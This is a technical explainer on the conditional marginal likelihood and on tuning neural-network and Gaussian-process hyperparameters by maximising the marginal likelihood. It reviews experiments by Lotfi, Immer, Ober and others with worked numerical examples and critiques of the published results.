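The log conditional marginal likelihood is the log marginal likelihood of the last n − m points, with the posterior from the first m points as the prior. It equals the log marginal likelihood of all n points minus that of the first m.

In the first section's Gaussian example, widening the prior on the mean lowered the marginal likelihood without limit but barely changed the predictions. The table shows the part of each score that depends on the prior variance, for 100 points where both the full set and the first ten average zero.

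| Prior variance | Full score, 100 points | Last 90 points given the first 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.31 | −1.11 |
| 100 | −4.61 | −1.15 |
| 10,000 | −6.91 | −1.15 |

Ten points are enough to remove nearly all the effect of the prior. In the earlier comparison of a broad prior with a narrow, badly placed one, dropping only the first point reverses the ranking.

The idea predates Bayesian deep learning. In 1996, James Berger and Luis Pericchi used it to compare hypotheses under improper priors, such as a uniform density over the whole number line. Multiplying such a density by a constant leaves the posterior unchanged but multiplies the marginal likelihood, so the Bayes factor between two models could take any value. Their intrinsic Bayes factor uses a few data points (one is enough for the mean of a Gaussian) to turn each improper prior into a proper posterior. It then compares the models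 on the remaining data, and the arbitrary constants cancel.

Berger and Pericchi set aside as few points as possible to test hypotheses with nearly all the data, whereas Lotfi and colleagues set aside most of the data because they want to know how a trained model will predict, as in the truncated cross-validation sum of Fong and Holmes.

Unlike the full marginal likelihood, the conditional one depends on which points come first. Averaging over several random orders reduces this dependence, and a single random split may be enough when both parts are large.

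### Estimating it from posterior samples

The conditional marginal likelihood is an average over the posterior from the first m points:

p(dₘ₊₁, …, dₙ | d₁, …, dₘ) = ∫ p(dₘ₊₁, …, dₙ | w) p(w | d₁, …, dₘ) dw

We can therefore estimate the conditional marginal likelihood by drawing weights from that posterior and averaging their likelihoods on the remaining points. Estimating the full marginal likelihood this way means drawing weights from the prior, which almost never produces a network that fits the labels. Networks drawn after training on most of the images already classify many of the others correctly. The conditional estimate also uses only the networks' outputs, so it has no determinant and no penalty that grows with the number of weights.

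The estimate can still be far too low. Suppose a regular model has 1,000 parameters that the data determine well, and we condition on 40,000 points and score 10,000. Under the usual large-sample approximations, a typical posterior draw has a log-likelihood about 140 nats below the exact conditional score, and averaging 20 draws closes only about 30 nats of that gap. The exact score predicts each of the 10,000 points with a posterior updated on the points before it. Twenty draws from the posterior given only the first 40,000 points are unlikely to include weights that fit the remaining points as well as the updated posterior does.

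### Nine frequencies against three

The sine and cosine example of Lotfi and colleagues has an exact answer for both scores. The true function is

f(x) = Σ [ a_d sin(dx) + b_d cos(dx) ], summed over d = 1 to 9

They drew the true coefficients for frequency d from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1/d², picked 100 inputs at random between 0 and 1, and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Both candidate models gave every coefficient a prior standard deviation of 1. The conditional scores are averages over 200 random orders.

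| Model | All 100 points | Last points given 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Nine frequencies | 28.9 | 28.9 |
| Three frequencies | 53.8 | 11.45 |

The nine-frequency model has the lower full score but the higher conditional score, and it also fits the true function much better.

However, the 28.9 in the last column looks like an error. A model that assumes a noise level of 0.1 never gives a point a density above 3.99, so 15 points can add at most 20.8 nats. In the learning curves, the nine-frequency model makes up a deficit of 24.9 nats between 100 and 297 points, or about 0.13 per point. At that rate, its conditional score over 15 points would be roughly 13.3. The ranking still reverses, but the lead would be about 1.9 nats instead of the published 17.

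The three-frequency model builds its lead over about the first 50 points. At the ninth frequency, the prior's standard deviation is 81 times that of the true coefficients. Functions drawn from the nine-frequency prior have a typical height of 3, compared with 1.7 for the three-frequency prior and about 1 for the true function. The larger model therefore starts with poor predictions, and it has more coefficients to learn. By about 50 points, the data have corrected most of this early disadvantage, and the smaller model's missing frequencies become the bigger problem. Conditioning on 85 points keeps only this later part of the curves.

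The better prior described earlier, whose scale shrinks with frequency as the true coefficients do, removes the nine-frequency model's early deficit and leaves its conditional score about the same. Dropping the early terms is therefore most useful when nobody knows how to write a good prior, as with most neural networks.

### Results on image classifiers

Lotfi and colleagues computed the conditional score for the same 25 convolutional and residual networks on which the Laplace estimate had ranked so badly. For each network they

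1. trained on 80% of the training images and fitted a Laplace Gaussian to the solution;
2. used another 5% to decide how much to shrink the Gaussian's variance, choosing the value that gave the model average the highest accuracy;
3. scored the remaining 15% with a model average over 20 draws.

They then compared the scores with the test performance of networks trained on all the images.

On CIFAR-100, the conditional marginal likelihood correlated positively with the test accuracy and test log-likelihood of both the model average and the single trained network, at each of six prior precisions from 100 down to one millionth. The results on CIFAR-10 were similar. For the six well-known classifiers trained on 250 to 45,000 images, its correlation with test log-likelihood stayed positive at every training set size, while the Laplace estimate's correlation turned negative.

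In these experiments, the conditional score leaves out the early predictions and also replaces the Laplace approximation, which is based on curvature, with a direct measurement on held-out images. Because both changes were made at once, the improvement does not show how much of the earlier failure came from the marginal likelihood itself and how much from the approximation.

The largest plain convolutional networks did not follow the trend, because their overconfidence lowered their conditional scores. Temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence, divides the scores from which a network computes its output probabilities by a single number, usually fitted on held-out data. In a two-class problem, dividing by 2 turns a probability of 99.9% into 96.9%. The predicted class stays the same, but the penalty for a mistake falls from 6.9 nats to 3.5. After temperature scaling, the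 conditional score followed accuracy more closely, especially among the large networks.

In another test on convolutional networks, Lotfi and colleagues replaced the Laplace draws with samples from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, at prior precisions of 100, 1 and 0.0001. They used no data augmentation and did not temper the posterior. The scores again rose with accuracy and test log-likelihood, except for the largest, overconfident networks. The earlier result therefore did not depend on the Laplace Gaussian. But these samplers also have errors, as Hitchcock and Hoogland found on deep linear networks.

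### Predicting points jointly or one at a time

The conditional marginal likelihood is the joint probability of all the held-out points, whereas an ordinary validation log-likelihood evaluates each point separately under the same posterior.

Lotfi and colleagues illustrate the difference with two held-out points and two equally probable settings of the weights. The first setting gives the points probabilities of 10% and 90%, and the second gives them 90% and 10%. The model average gives each point 50%, so multiplying the separate predictions gives 0.25. The joint probability is

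½ (0.1 × 0.9) + ½ (0.9 × 0.1) = 0.09

The chain rule explains the gap. Seeing the first point raises the probability of the second setting to 90%, and that setting predicts the second point badly. The updated model average gives the second point only 18%, so the joint probability is 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09. If both settings gave both points 50%, the joint and separate calculations would both give 0.25. If one setting gave both points 90% and the other gave both 10%, the joint probability would be higher, at 0.41.

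*Bayesian Model Selection* (Kirsch, 2023) draws the same distinction. Joint quantities include what the model learns from the held-out points as it goes through them, while individual quantities resemble performance on a validation or test set. An image classifier that labels photographs without further training does not learn from them, so the individual quantities are a better guide to its performance.

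The two scores can differ greatly when posterior draws make complementary mistakes, like the two networks in the PAC-Bayes section's coin-flip example. If an approximate posterior gives those networks equal weight, the separate log-probabilities of 7,500 held-out photographs total about −5,200. The joint log-probability is about −9,000, because the joint calculation soon puts most of the weight on whichever network is slightly ahead and loses the benefit of averaging. The conditional marginal likelihood, like the full one, therefore reflects little of the benefit of lasting diversity among the draws.

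The difference between the two scores is small when the posterior is narrow. For the regular model with 1,000 parameters, the joint score is about 13 nats higher over 10,000 points. Temperature scaling also tends to reduce the difference, because it moves extreme probabilities towards the middle, so the draws' predictions differ less.

### Deep kernel learning

In deep kernel learning, a neural network turns each input into a few numbers, and a Gaussian process predicts the target from those numbers. The network's weights are hyperparameters of the Gaussian process, and training adjusts them to maximise the marginal likelihood. For regression with Gaussian noise, the full and conditional marginal likelihoods both have exact formulas, so approximation error does not affect the comparison between them.

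Lotfi and colleagues trained such models on 100 to 700 points from several standard regression datasets. The networks had two hidden layers of 50 units, or about 3,200 weights for a dataset with ten inputs. They compared maximising the full score with maximising the conditional score given 90% of the training points. On small training sets, maximising the conditional score gave lower test errors and better test log-likelihoods. The gap in test error closed as the number of points grew, probably because early predictions make up a larger part of the full score when there are few data.

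They also tried the two scores in transfer learning, where a model trains on one task and is then used on a related one. In one experiment, the model estimated which way people were facing, with different people in the training and test sets. In the other, it trained on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, and then classified EMNIST characters. The table gives means and standard errors over ten random initialisations.

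| Task | Kernel | Full score | Conditional score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head pose, squared error | Radial basis function | 0.12 ± 0.04 | 0.066 ± 0.08 |
| Head pose, squared error | Spectral mixture | 0.10 ± 0.01 | 0.076 ± 0.05 |
| Characters, accuracy (%) | Cosine | 73.06 ± 2.36 | 75.34 ± 0.35 |
| Characters, accuracy (%) | Normalised cosine | 75.06 ± 1.10 | 76.03 ± 0.57 |
| Characters, accuracy (%) | Linear | 75.97 ± 0.70 | 75.64 ± 0.38 |

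Lotfi and colleagues write that the conditional score consistently did better, but the linear kernel is an exception, and none of the five differences exceeds its combined standard error. The regression results are better evidence because they show a trend over several datasets and many training-set sizes.

Maximising the conditional marginal likelihood also fits the hyperparameters to the held-out points, so Lotfi and colleagues do not expect it to prevent overfitting when there are many hyperparameters.

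### When the later part of the curve also misleads

Kirsch argues that a sum over part of a learning curve can still be higher for the worse model. A model may predict badly because its prior gives little probability to data like those observed, which matters less as data accumulate. It may also do so because no setting of its parameters matches the true source of the data, and more data cannot fix that. If the model with the better class of functions has the worse prior, the two learning curves cross. A sum that includes enough points from before the crossing is then higher for the model that ends up predicting worse.

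Kirsch demonstrates this on a simple binary regression task and applies the same criticism to summed training losses. The problem is worst in the low-data regime, but Kirsch warns that "low can still be a lot".

We can estimate how serious the problem is with the λ/n rule for expected excess loss. Suppose a larger model can eventually reach a loss 0.01 nats per image lower than a smaller one, but its learning coefficient is higher by 460. Their expected losses are equal at 46,000 images, so with 50,000 images the larger model predicts slightly better. If we condition on the first 40,000 images and sum the log predictive probabilities of the last 10,000, the smaller model still scores higher by about 2.6 nats.

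The same rule gives a range of crossing points for which the score picks the wrong model at 50,000 images:

| Share of the data conditioned on | Crossings that give the wrong ranking |
|---|---|
| None | About 4,600 to 50,000 images |
| 10% | 19,500 to 50,000 |
| 50% | 36,100 to 50,000 |
| 80% | 44,800 to 50,000 |
| 90% | 47,500 to 50,000 |

A late cut makes the mistake rarer and less serious. In the example, the larger model's advantage at 50,000 images is only 0.0008 nats per image. Validation loss on the same 80–20 split is slightly more prone to this mistake, because it compares the models after 40,000 images and so ranks them wrongly whenever their order changes between 40,000 and 50,000. The objection is therefore a strong argument against conditioning on too little data, but it gives no reason to replace the conditional score with validation loss on the same split.

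*A Critical Exploration of "Bayesian Model Selection, Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization in Neural Networks"*, Kirsch's review for the 2024 ICLR blog track, also questions how applicable and effective the score is in deep learning. The image experiments give some grounds for doubt. Twenty draws are too few to estimate the joint probability of thousands of labels accurately. Lotfi and colleagues define their score as that joint probability, but they describe calculating the log predictive likelihood of the held-out images under the model average, which could also mean that they averaged each image's probabilities separately. In that case, what they report as the conditional marginal likelihood is the model average's validation log-likelihood.

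### Where to split the data

In the deep kernel experiments, conditioning on a larger share of the data generally gave lower test errors, although the results did not depend strongly on the exact share. The extreme case is leave-one-out cross-validation, which conditions on all but one point. *Cross-validation and Bayes factors* shows that comparing two models this way with log-probabilities gives a geometric average of Bayes factors computed on parts of the data.

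Conditioning on most of the data makes the score less useful for testing hypotheses. Suppose one model fixes the mean of a Gaussian at zero, another gives the mean a prior variance of 1, and the sample mean is exactly zero. The Bayes factor in favour of the simpler model is about 10 with 100 points, 100 with 10,000 points and 1,000 with a million. If we condition on 80% of the points, the factor is about 1.12 in all three cases. This loses nearly all the evidence that the mean is zero, but it does no harm if the goal is prediction, because the two models predict almost identically.

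Statisticians disagree about how much this counts against leave-one-out cross-validation. Quentin Gronau and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers criticised it for favouring a simpler model too weakly when that model is true. *Comments on Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection* replies that this limitation is already known, and that the method's supporters do not recommend using it in this way.

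For image classifiers, noise also limits how late the split can be in practice. A later split leaves fewer held-out images, which makes the score from a single split noisier, and each additional split requires training the network again. If the difference in log-probability between two networks has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats across images, their average difference has a standard error of 0.006 nats on 7,500 held-out images and 0.022 on 500.

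### What it adds to validation loss

The conditional score needs held-out data, so it loses one of the main attractions of the marginal likelihood. It also adds a training run, because it requires a network trained on part of the data, and the chosen architecture must then be retrained on all of it. A Laplace estimate can score the network intended for use. Ordinary validation has the same drawbacks as the conditional score if the final network is to use all the data.

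On the image networks, the model average's validation log-likelihood correlated with test accuracy about as well as the conditional score did. Averaging over the posterior reduces overconfidence, and is therefore enough to explain why the conditional score ranked networks better than the single trained network's validation log-likelihood did. The image results do not show a further benefit from predicting the held-out labels jointly.

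Lotfi and colleagues suggest that the conditional score can be more efficient than standard cross-validation when there are thousands of hyperparameters, because they can be tuned by following its gradient. This helps in deep kernel learning. But the separate predictions of a Gaussian process also have an exact formula and a gradient. The experiments compared the conditional score with the full marginal likelihood, not with a score based on those predictions.

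The conditional score can also tighten the PAC-Bayes bound of Germain and colleagues, if it replaces p(D) and the number of held-out points replaces n. In the earlier example with probabilities of at least 1%, a full log marginal likelihood of −15,000 on 50,000 images gave an upper bound of 1.21 on the average log-loss. If the last 10,000 images have a conditional log marginal likelihood of −1,000, the bound falls to 0.44. However, a standard held-out bound gives 0.16 for a network trained only on the first 40,000 images, if its average log-loss on the last 10,000 is 0.10. The PAC-Bayes bound is useful mainly for guaranteeing the performance of a posterior conditioned on all 50,000 images.

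## Tuning hyperparameters by maximising the marginal likelihood

Gradient ascent on the marginal likelihood can also tune the hyperparameters of a single architecture. Suppose a network has 20 layers and each needs its own prior precision. Testing every combination of five values per layer on a validation set would take 5²⁰ training runs, or about 95 trillion. One gradient of the marginal likelihood gives a direction for changing all 20 precisions at once, using only the training data.

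The training loss has a gradient too, but it can't choose a prior precision, because weaker weight decay always lets the network fit the training labels at least as well. The Laplace estimate includes the complexity penalty. If we hold the weights and curvatures fixed and set the estimate's derivative with respect to a layer's precision λ to zero, we get

λ = γ / ‖w‖², where γ = Σ hᵢ / (hᵢ + λ)

A direction adds nearly 1 to γ if the data's curvature hᵢ is much larger than λ, and nearly 0 if it is much smaller, so γ roughly counts the directions that the data determine. If a layer's weights have a squared norm of 50 and γ is 200, the best precision is 200/50 = 4.

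### Tuning during training

Immer and colleagues pause training every few epochs to recompute the curvature and adjust the prior precisions to raise the Laplace estimate. The same gradient steps can adjust a regression network's noise level or a classifier's temperature. They reliably tuned up to about 400 settings in a residual network. On a small regression problem, they started the procedure from three very different precisions, and each run reached the optimum that a grid search had found.

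They then compared it with cross-validation on eight standard regression datasets, using networks with one hidden layer of 50 units. With the full curvature matrix, the tuned networks had a higher average test log-likelihood than cross-validated MAP networks on seven datasets, though sometimes by less than the standard error. On the eighth, yacht, the tuned networks scored much worse, −5.89 against −2.30. The Kronecker-factored version scored −1.48 there, so the failure depended on the curvature approximation.

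The results for image classifiers, with the Kronecker-factored version, were as follows:

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy, baseline | Accuracy, tuned | Test log-likelihood, baseline | Test log-likelihood, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected | 98.2% | 98.4% | −0.061 | −0.053 |
| MNIST | Convolutional | 99.4% | 99.5% | −0.017 | −0.016 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fully connected | 88.1% | 89.8% | −0.347 | −0.305 |
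| Fashion-MNIST | Convolutional | 91.4% | 92.1% | −0.258 | −0.233 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 77.4% | 80.5% | −0.680 | −0.644 |
| CIFAR-10 | Residual | 83.7% | 86.1% | −1.060 | −0.595 |

The residual network's baseline used another group's published settings, and the other baselines used a cross-validated prior precision. The tuned networks had a separate prior precision for every layer, so part of the gain may come from the extra settings rather than from using the marginal likelihood to choose them. With data augmentation, the residual baseline matched the tuned network's accuracy. But cross-validation could have tried only two settings in the time that tuning took.

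People can also tune a Laplace approximation directly for a measure such as log-likelihood. Weber and colleagues write that this often gives better predictions, but that the marginal likelihood takes less computation because it avoids inverting matrices. In their test on a noisy sine wave, direct tuning gave the better log-likelihood in only 9 of 16 comparisons.

### Why the marginal likelihood can find a symmetry

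A classifier is invariant to rotation if rotating an image never changes the classifier's output. The training loss does not favour such a classifier, because a flexible network can fit the same labels without being invariant.

The chain-rule product explains why the marginal likelihood can favour the constraint. Suppose a function takes the same value at a point and at its mirror image, and we observe 1 at both, with a noise variance of 0.01. We compare two Gaussian processes, each with a prior variance of 1 at both points. One treats the two values as independent, while the other is invariant, so it gives both points the same value. Both can fit the two observations equally well. For the first observation, both models have a log-density of −1.42. For the second, the independent model again has −1.42, but the invariant model now predicts a value close to 1 and has +1.04. The invariant model's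 log marginal likelihood is therefore about 2.5 nats higher. If the second observation had been −1, it would have been about 97 nats lower.

van der Wilk, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Invariances using the Marginal Likelihood*, used this to learn symmetries in Gaussian processes. They averaged an ordinary function over randomly transformed copies of each input, which makes the average insensitive to those transformations. The range of the transformations, such as the largest rotation, is then a hyperparameter of the kernel. They tuned it by following the gradient of a variational bound.

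One test used randomly rotated MNIST digits, which the model had to classify as odd or even. The range of rotations it learned was about right when the digits were rotated by up to 90 degrees either way, but too small when they were rotated by up to 180 degrees. On ordinary MNIST, the error was 2.15% with a standard kernel, 2.08% with learned rotations, and 1.35% when shifts, scalings and shears were learned as well.

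On fully rotated digits, models with the correct rotation range fixed in advance did better than models that had to learn it. The fixed-range models also had higher bounds on the marginal likelihood, so the higher bound did correspond to the better model, but the optimiser failed to reach it.

### Learned invariances in neural networks

Immer, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations*, did the same for neural networks with a Kronecker-factored Laplace estimate. Their network averages its outputs over S transformed copies of each image. Six hyperparameters, all starting at zero, set the ranges of horizontal and vertical shifts, rotation, horizontal and vertical scaling, and shear. Because the copies share one averaged output, each image still counts as one observation, unlike in ordinary data augmentation.

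A fully connected network learned the right type and amount of invariance on modified MNIST datasets. The table gives test accuracies for a residual network on CIFAR-10. Augerino is an earlier method that adds a term to the training loss that rewards wider transformations.

| Version of CIFAR-10 | No invariance | Augerino | Marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.1% | 79.0% | 84.2% |
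| Fully rotated | 54.2% | 75.4% | 79.5% |
| Shifted | 69.7% | 73.7% | 79.2% |
| Scaled | 66.1% | 72.1% | 76.0% |

On the fully rotated images, the tuned network needed only a tenth of the data to match the accuracy that the network without invariance reached with all of it. These are large gains, but the comparison omits hand-chosen augmentation, which most practitioners would use.

The method multiplies the time and memory needed for each gradient by S, though the batch estimates described earlier reduce these requirements. It also needs a good curvature approximation. Diagonal approximations were good enough for tuning weight decay but gave worse results here. On the scaled images, the network sometimes learned to ignore shifts instead of changes in scale. The researchers suspect this happened because the images were scaled equally in both directions, while the method draws the two scalings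 independently.

*Noether's razor* extends the approach to physics, where symmetries correspond to conserved quantities. *Noether's razor* (2024) tunes the symmetry parameters with a variational bound.

A last-layer Laplace estimate takes less compute, but it can miss the symmetry altogether. *On Equivariant Model Selection through the Lens of Uncertainty* (van der Linden, Timans et al., 2025) compares four versions of one network, each with a different built-in rotation symmetry, on five properties of about 130,000 molecules. The same version had the lowest test error for all five properties. The estimate was highest for that version on only one property, and on two properties it was highest for the version with the most test error. The estimate has no penalty for the earlier layers, which contain the symmetry.

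### One precision per weight

Tuning can even give each weight its own prior precision. Dhahri, Immer and colleagues (2024) did this in *Shaving Weights with Occam's Razor* to prepare networks for pruning, which removes weights to make a network smaller. If the data hardly constrain a weight, raising its precision increases the marginal likelihood, and training then shrinks the weight towards zero. They also tried one precision per layer, and one for each unit's incoming and outgoing weights.

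After training, they scored each weight by its squared value times its posterior precision and removed the weights with the lowest scores. The table gives the accuracy of a residual network on CIFAR-10 after pruning by this score.

| Weights removed | Ordinary training | Tuned precisions |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 88.1% | 90.8% |
| 90% | 64.1% | 90.7% |
| 95% | 37.5% | 90.0% |
| 99% | 17.3% | 66.3% |

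Tuning this many precisions removes any useful PAC-Bayes guarantee, yet the networks still generalised. One reason may be that every prior stayed centred on zero. Suppose a weight's best fit to the data is ten standard errors from zero. Even with the best prior width, the log marginal likelihood is 2.8 nats below the best-fit log-likelihood. If we could also tune the prior's centre, we could remove this gap by centring the prior on the fitted value and shrinking the width to zero.

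Tuning precisions can still fit some noise. In a linear model with independent estimates, tuning the precision of a weight whose true value is zero fails to remove the weight about a third of the time. On average, the tuning raises the log marginal likelihood by 0.12 nats compared with leaving the weight out, so a thousand such weights would raise it by about 120 nats, even though their true values are all zero.

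### A prior mean fitted to the data

Lotfi and colleagues show what happens when tuning can move the centre of the prior. They used a small neural network as the mean function m of a Gaussian process and trained its weights by maximising the exact log marginal likelihood,

−½ log det(K + σ²I) − ½ (y − m)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ (y − m) + constant

Here K is the kernel matrix, σ² is the noise variance and y contains the targets. The network appears only in the second term, which measures fit, so the log-determinant does not penalise the network's flexibility.

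If there are 100 training points and the mean passes through all of them, the second term is zero. Reducing the standard deviations of the noise and the kernel by a factor of ten then raises the score by 230 nats, and each further tenfold reduction adds the same amount, without limit. This is a version of MacKay's Sure Thing. In Lotfi and colleagues' example, the fitted model made poor and overconfident predictions outside the training region. Lotfi and colleagues warn that MacKay's advice to look for better models when evidence and test error disagree could lead to the same kind of overfitting.

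### Deep kernels

In deep kernel learning, the network's weights affect K instead of the mean, so the log-determinant depends on them. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021) found that this often does not prevent overfitting, although the method's original proponents expected it to.

They first fitted 200 points from a one-dimensional problem. An ordinary Gaussian process gave a smooth curve, while the deep kernel gave a jagged one, with very inaccurate predictions outside the range of the data. The deep kernel overfitted more than the same network trained on squared error. Under the tuned kernel, almost all the points were nearly perfectly correlated, and runs that ended with less correlation had lower marginal likelihoods.

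Ober and colleagues explain this using the kernel's overall amplitude, which nearly everyone tunes. At the best amplitude, the fit term equals −N/2 for N data points, whatever the rest of the kernel is. Two tuned kernels can therefore differ in marginal likelihood only through the log-determinant term, which improves as the points become more correlated.

Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, object that the fit still matters because the best amplitude depends on how well the kernel fits the data. If the fit did not matter, they argue, maximising the marginal likelihood would always give even a simple kernel an enormous length-scale (the distance over which its functions vary), and ordinary Gaussian process fits would look almost like straight lines.

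They are right about the algebra, as an example with two noise-free observations shows. If both targets are 1, raising the prior correlation from 0 to 0.99 and retuning the amplitude raises the log marginal likelihood by 2.65 nats. If the targets are 1 and −1, the same change lowers it by 2.65 nats, so the correlation helps only when the targets agree.

But training a deep kernel can change which points are correlated. With enough weights, the network can map each input to a number close to its own noisy target. The Gaussian process then only has to fit a nearly straight line, so it can have high correlations and a close fit at the same time. A simple kernel with one length-scale can't rearrange its inputs like this. The objection therefore corrects the explanation but doesn't explain the overfitting in the experiments, and Wilson and colleagues accept that the marginal likelihood can overfit.

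On the real dataset energy, the log marginal likelihood per point was −0.07 for a standard Gaussian process and 3.01 for a deep kernel trained on all the data at each step. Training the deep kernel on small batches instead gave a bound of only 1.21 but a better test log-likelihood. Ober and colleagues conclude that deep kernels work in practice mainly because the noise from small batches limits overfitting.

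They then predicted people's ages from 23,708 photographs of faces, starting from a pretrained network and changing only the batch size:

| Data augmentation | Batch size | Variational bound | Training log-likelihood | Test log-likelihood | Test error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 100 | 1.03 | 1.20 | −4.74 | 0.38 |
| No | 200 | 1.43 | 1.60 | −10.43 | 0.34 |
| Yes | 100 | 0.14 | 0.30 | −0.76 | 0.35 |
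| Yes | 200 | 0.45 | 0.63 | −1.55 | 0.35 |

With larger batches, the bound rose and the test log-likelihood fell, both with and without augmentation. The test error did not get worse, so the log-likelihood fell because of worse uncertainty estimates rather than worse age predictions.

### Functions too smooth and priors too narrow

With little data, maximising the marginal likelihood can also choose a model that is too simple. A short length-scale lets the function vary quickly, but the model must then learn each part of the curve separately. Until it has enough data, its predictions can be worse than those of a model with a long length-scale, which fits a smooth function and treats the variation as noise.

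Maximising the marginal likelihood can select too smooth a model when data are scarce. Suppose a function has 20 separate stretches, and its value in each is either 0.4 or −0.4, observed with noise of variance 1. An extremely smooth model predicts zero everywhere, while a rougher model learns a separate level for each stretch, with a prior variance of 1. With five points per stretch, the rougher model already predicts new points slightly better, by 0.013 nats each, but its log marginal likelihood is on average 2.9 nats lower, so tuning would typically choose the smooth model. With 20 points per stretch, the rougher model's log marginal likelihood is on average 9.6 nats higher, so tuning would typically choose the rougher model.

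Lotfi and colleagues describe a similar problem with the width of the prior. Suppose the weights that generalise best are large, some much smaller weights fit moderately well, and the weights in between fit badly. A prior wide enough to include the best weights also gives probability to many bad ones.

In a network with 100 weights, for example, each weight might be ten times as large in the best solution as in the moderate one. A prior matched to the larger weights then has a density at the best solution that is 10¹⁰⁰ times lower than a narrower prior's density at the moderate one. If both solutions occupy regions of the same size, this is a penalty of 230 nats. If the better solution gains 0.01 nats per label, offsetting the penalty takes 23,000 labels. With fewer labels, tuning selects the narrower prior, under which the better solution is extremely improbable.

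The conditional marginal likelihood reduces both problems.

### Overfitting or estimation error

These failures can occur even when we know the marginal likelihood exactly. Tuning can also fail by raising the estimate of the marginal likelihood without raising its true value. A better estimator might help with this failure, but it won't help if maximising the true marginal likelihood causes overfitting.

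For regression with a Gaussian process, the score is exact, so if it rises while performance on held-out data falls, the problem is with the score itself. For a neural network, the score is only estimated, so the estimate needs separate checks. One check is to change the network without changing its function or its exact marginal likelihood. Pal and Rai derive the prior precision that maximises the Laplace estimate for a network with a single ReLU unit. In the earlier example, this precision is 0.50 when the two weights are both 1, but 0.11 when they are 3 and 1/3. The function is the same in both cases, so the difference is due to estimation error.

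Another check is to re-estimate the marginal likelihood at the old and new settings with a more accurate method, such as using a full curvature matrix on a small version of the network. If the improvement disappears, it probably came from an error in the original estimate.

Random labels could help to detect both problems. Guessing uniformly among ten classes gives 50,000 labels a log likelihood of about −115,000 nats. If the prior is fixed in advance, the probability that the log marginal likelihood of random labels exceeds this score by more than b nats is at most e^(−b). We can therefore train a network on random labels without tuning its hyperparameters, and if the estimated log marginal likelihood is well above −115,000, the estimate is too high. If the estimate rises above this level only when we tune the hyperparameters on the random labels, the tuning has probably fitted the prior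 to noise.

The optimiser can also fail to find the best solution, as it did on the rotated digits. Restarting it from other settings can reveal this, because a better solution will have a higher marginal likelihood.

### Reducing the damage

The simplest remedy is to tune fewer hyperparameters. On CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 500, Ober and colleagues compared tuning all the weights of a pretrained deep kernel with freezing the network and tuning only the Gaussian process on top. Both versions reached 79% test accuracy, but the frozen one had a better test log-likelihood, −1.07 against −1.45.

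If we need many hyperparameters, we can give them a prior and average over their posterior instead of choosing the best values. Ober and colleagues did this for the weights of the deep kernel. On the one-dimensional problem, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo removed the overfitting. On the face photographs without augmentation, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics gave a test log-likelihood of 0.42, compared with −4.74 for the tuned version with the same batch size. But an ordinary network sampled the same way reached 0.39, so most of the gain came from averaging over the weights. On CIFAR-10, the sampled deep kernel reached −1.11, which was much better than the sampled network's −1.89 but hardly better than the tuned deep kernel's −1.13. Averaging requires storing many sets of weights and running all of them at test time.

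A prior on the hyperparameters does less to prevent overfitting if we still choose a single best value. Ober and colleagues applied a small weight decay to the deep kernels in their regression experiments, but the models trained on all the data at once still overfitted badly.

A validation set far too small to tune hundreds of settings is still a useful check, because it is only needed to compare the tuned model with a simpler one. With the spread between images assumed in the last section, 1,000 held-out images are enough to detect an average difference of about 0.03 nats. In the face experiment with augmentation, doubling the batch size improved the variational bound but lowered the test log-likelihood by 0.79 nats per image. A small validation set would probably have revealed this drop.
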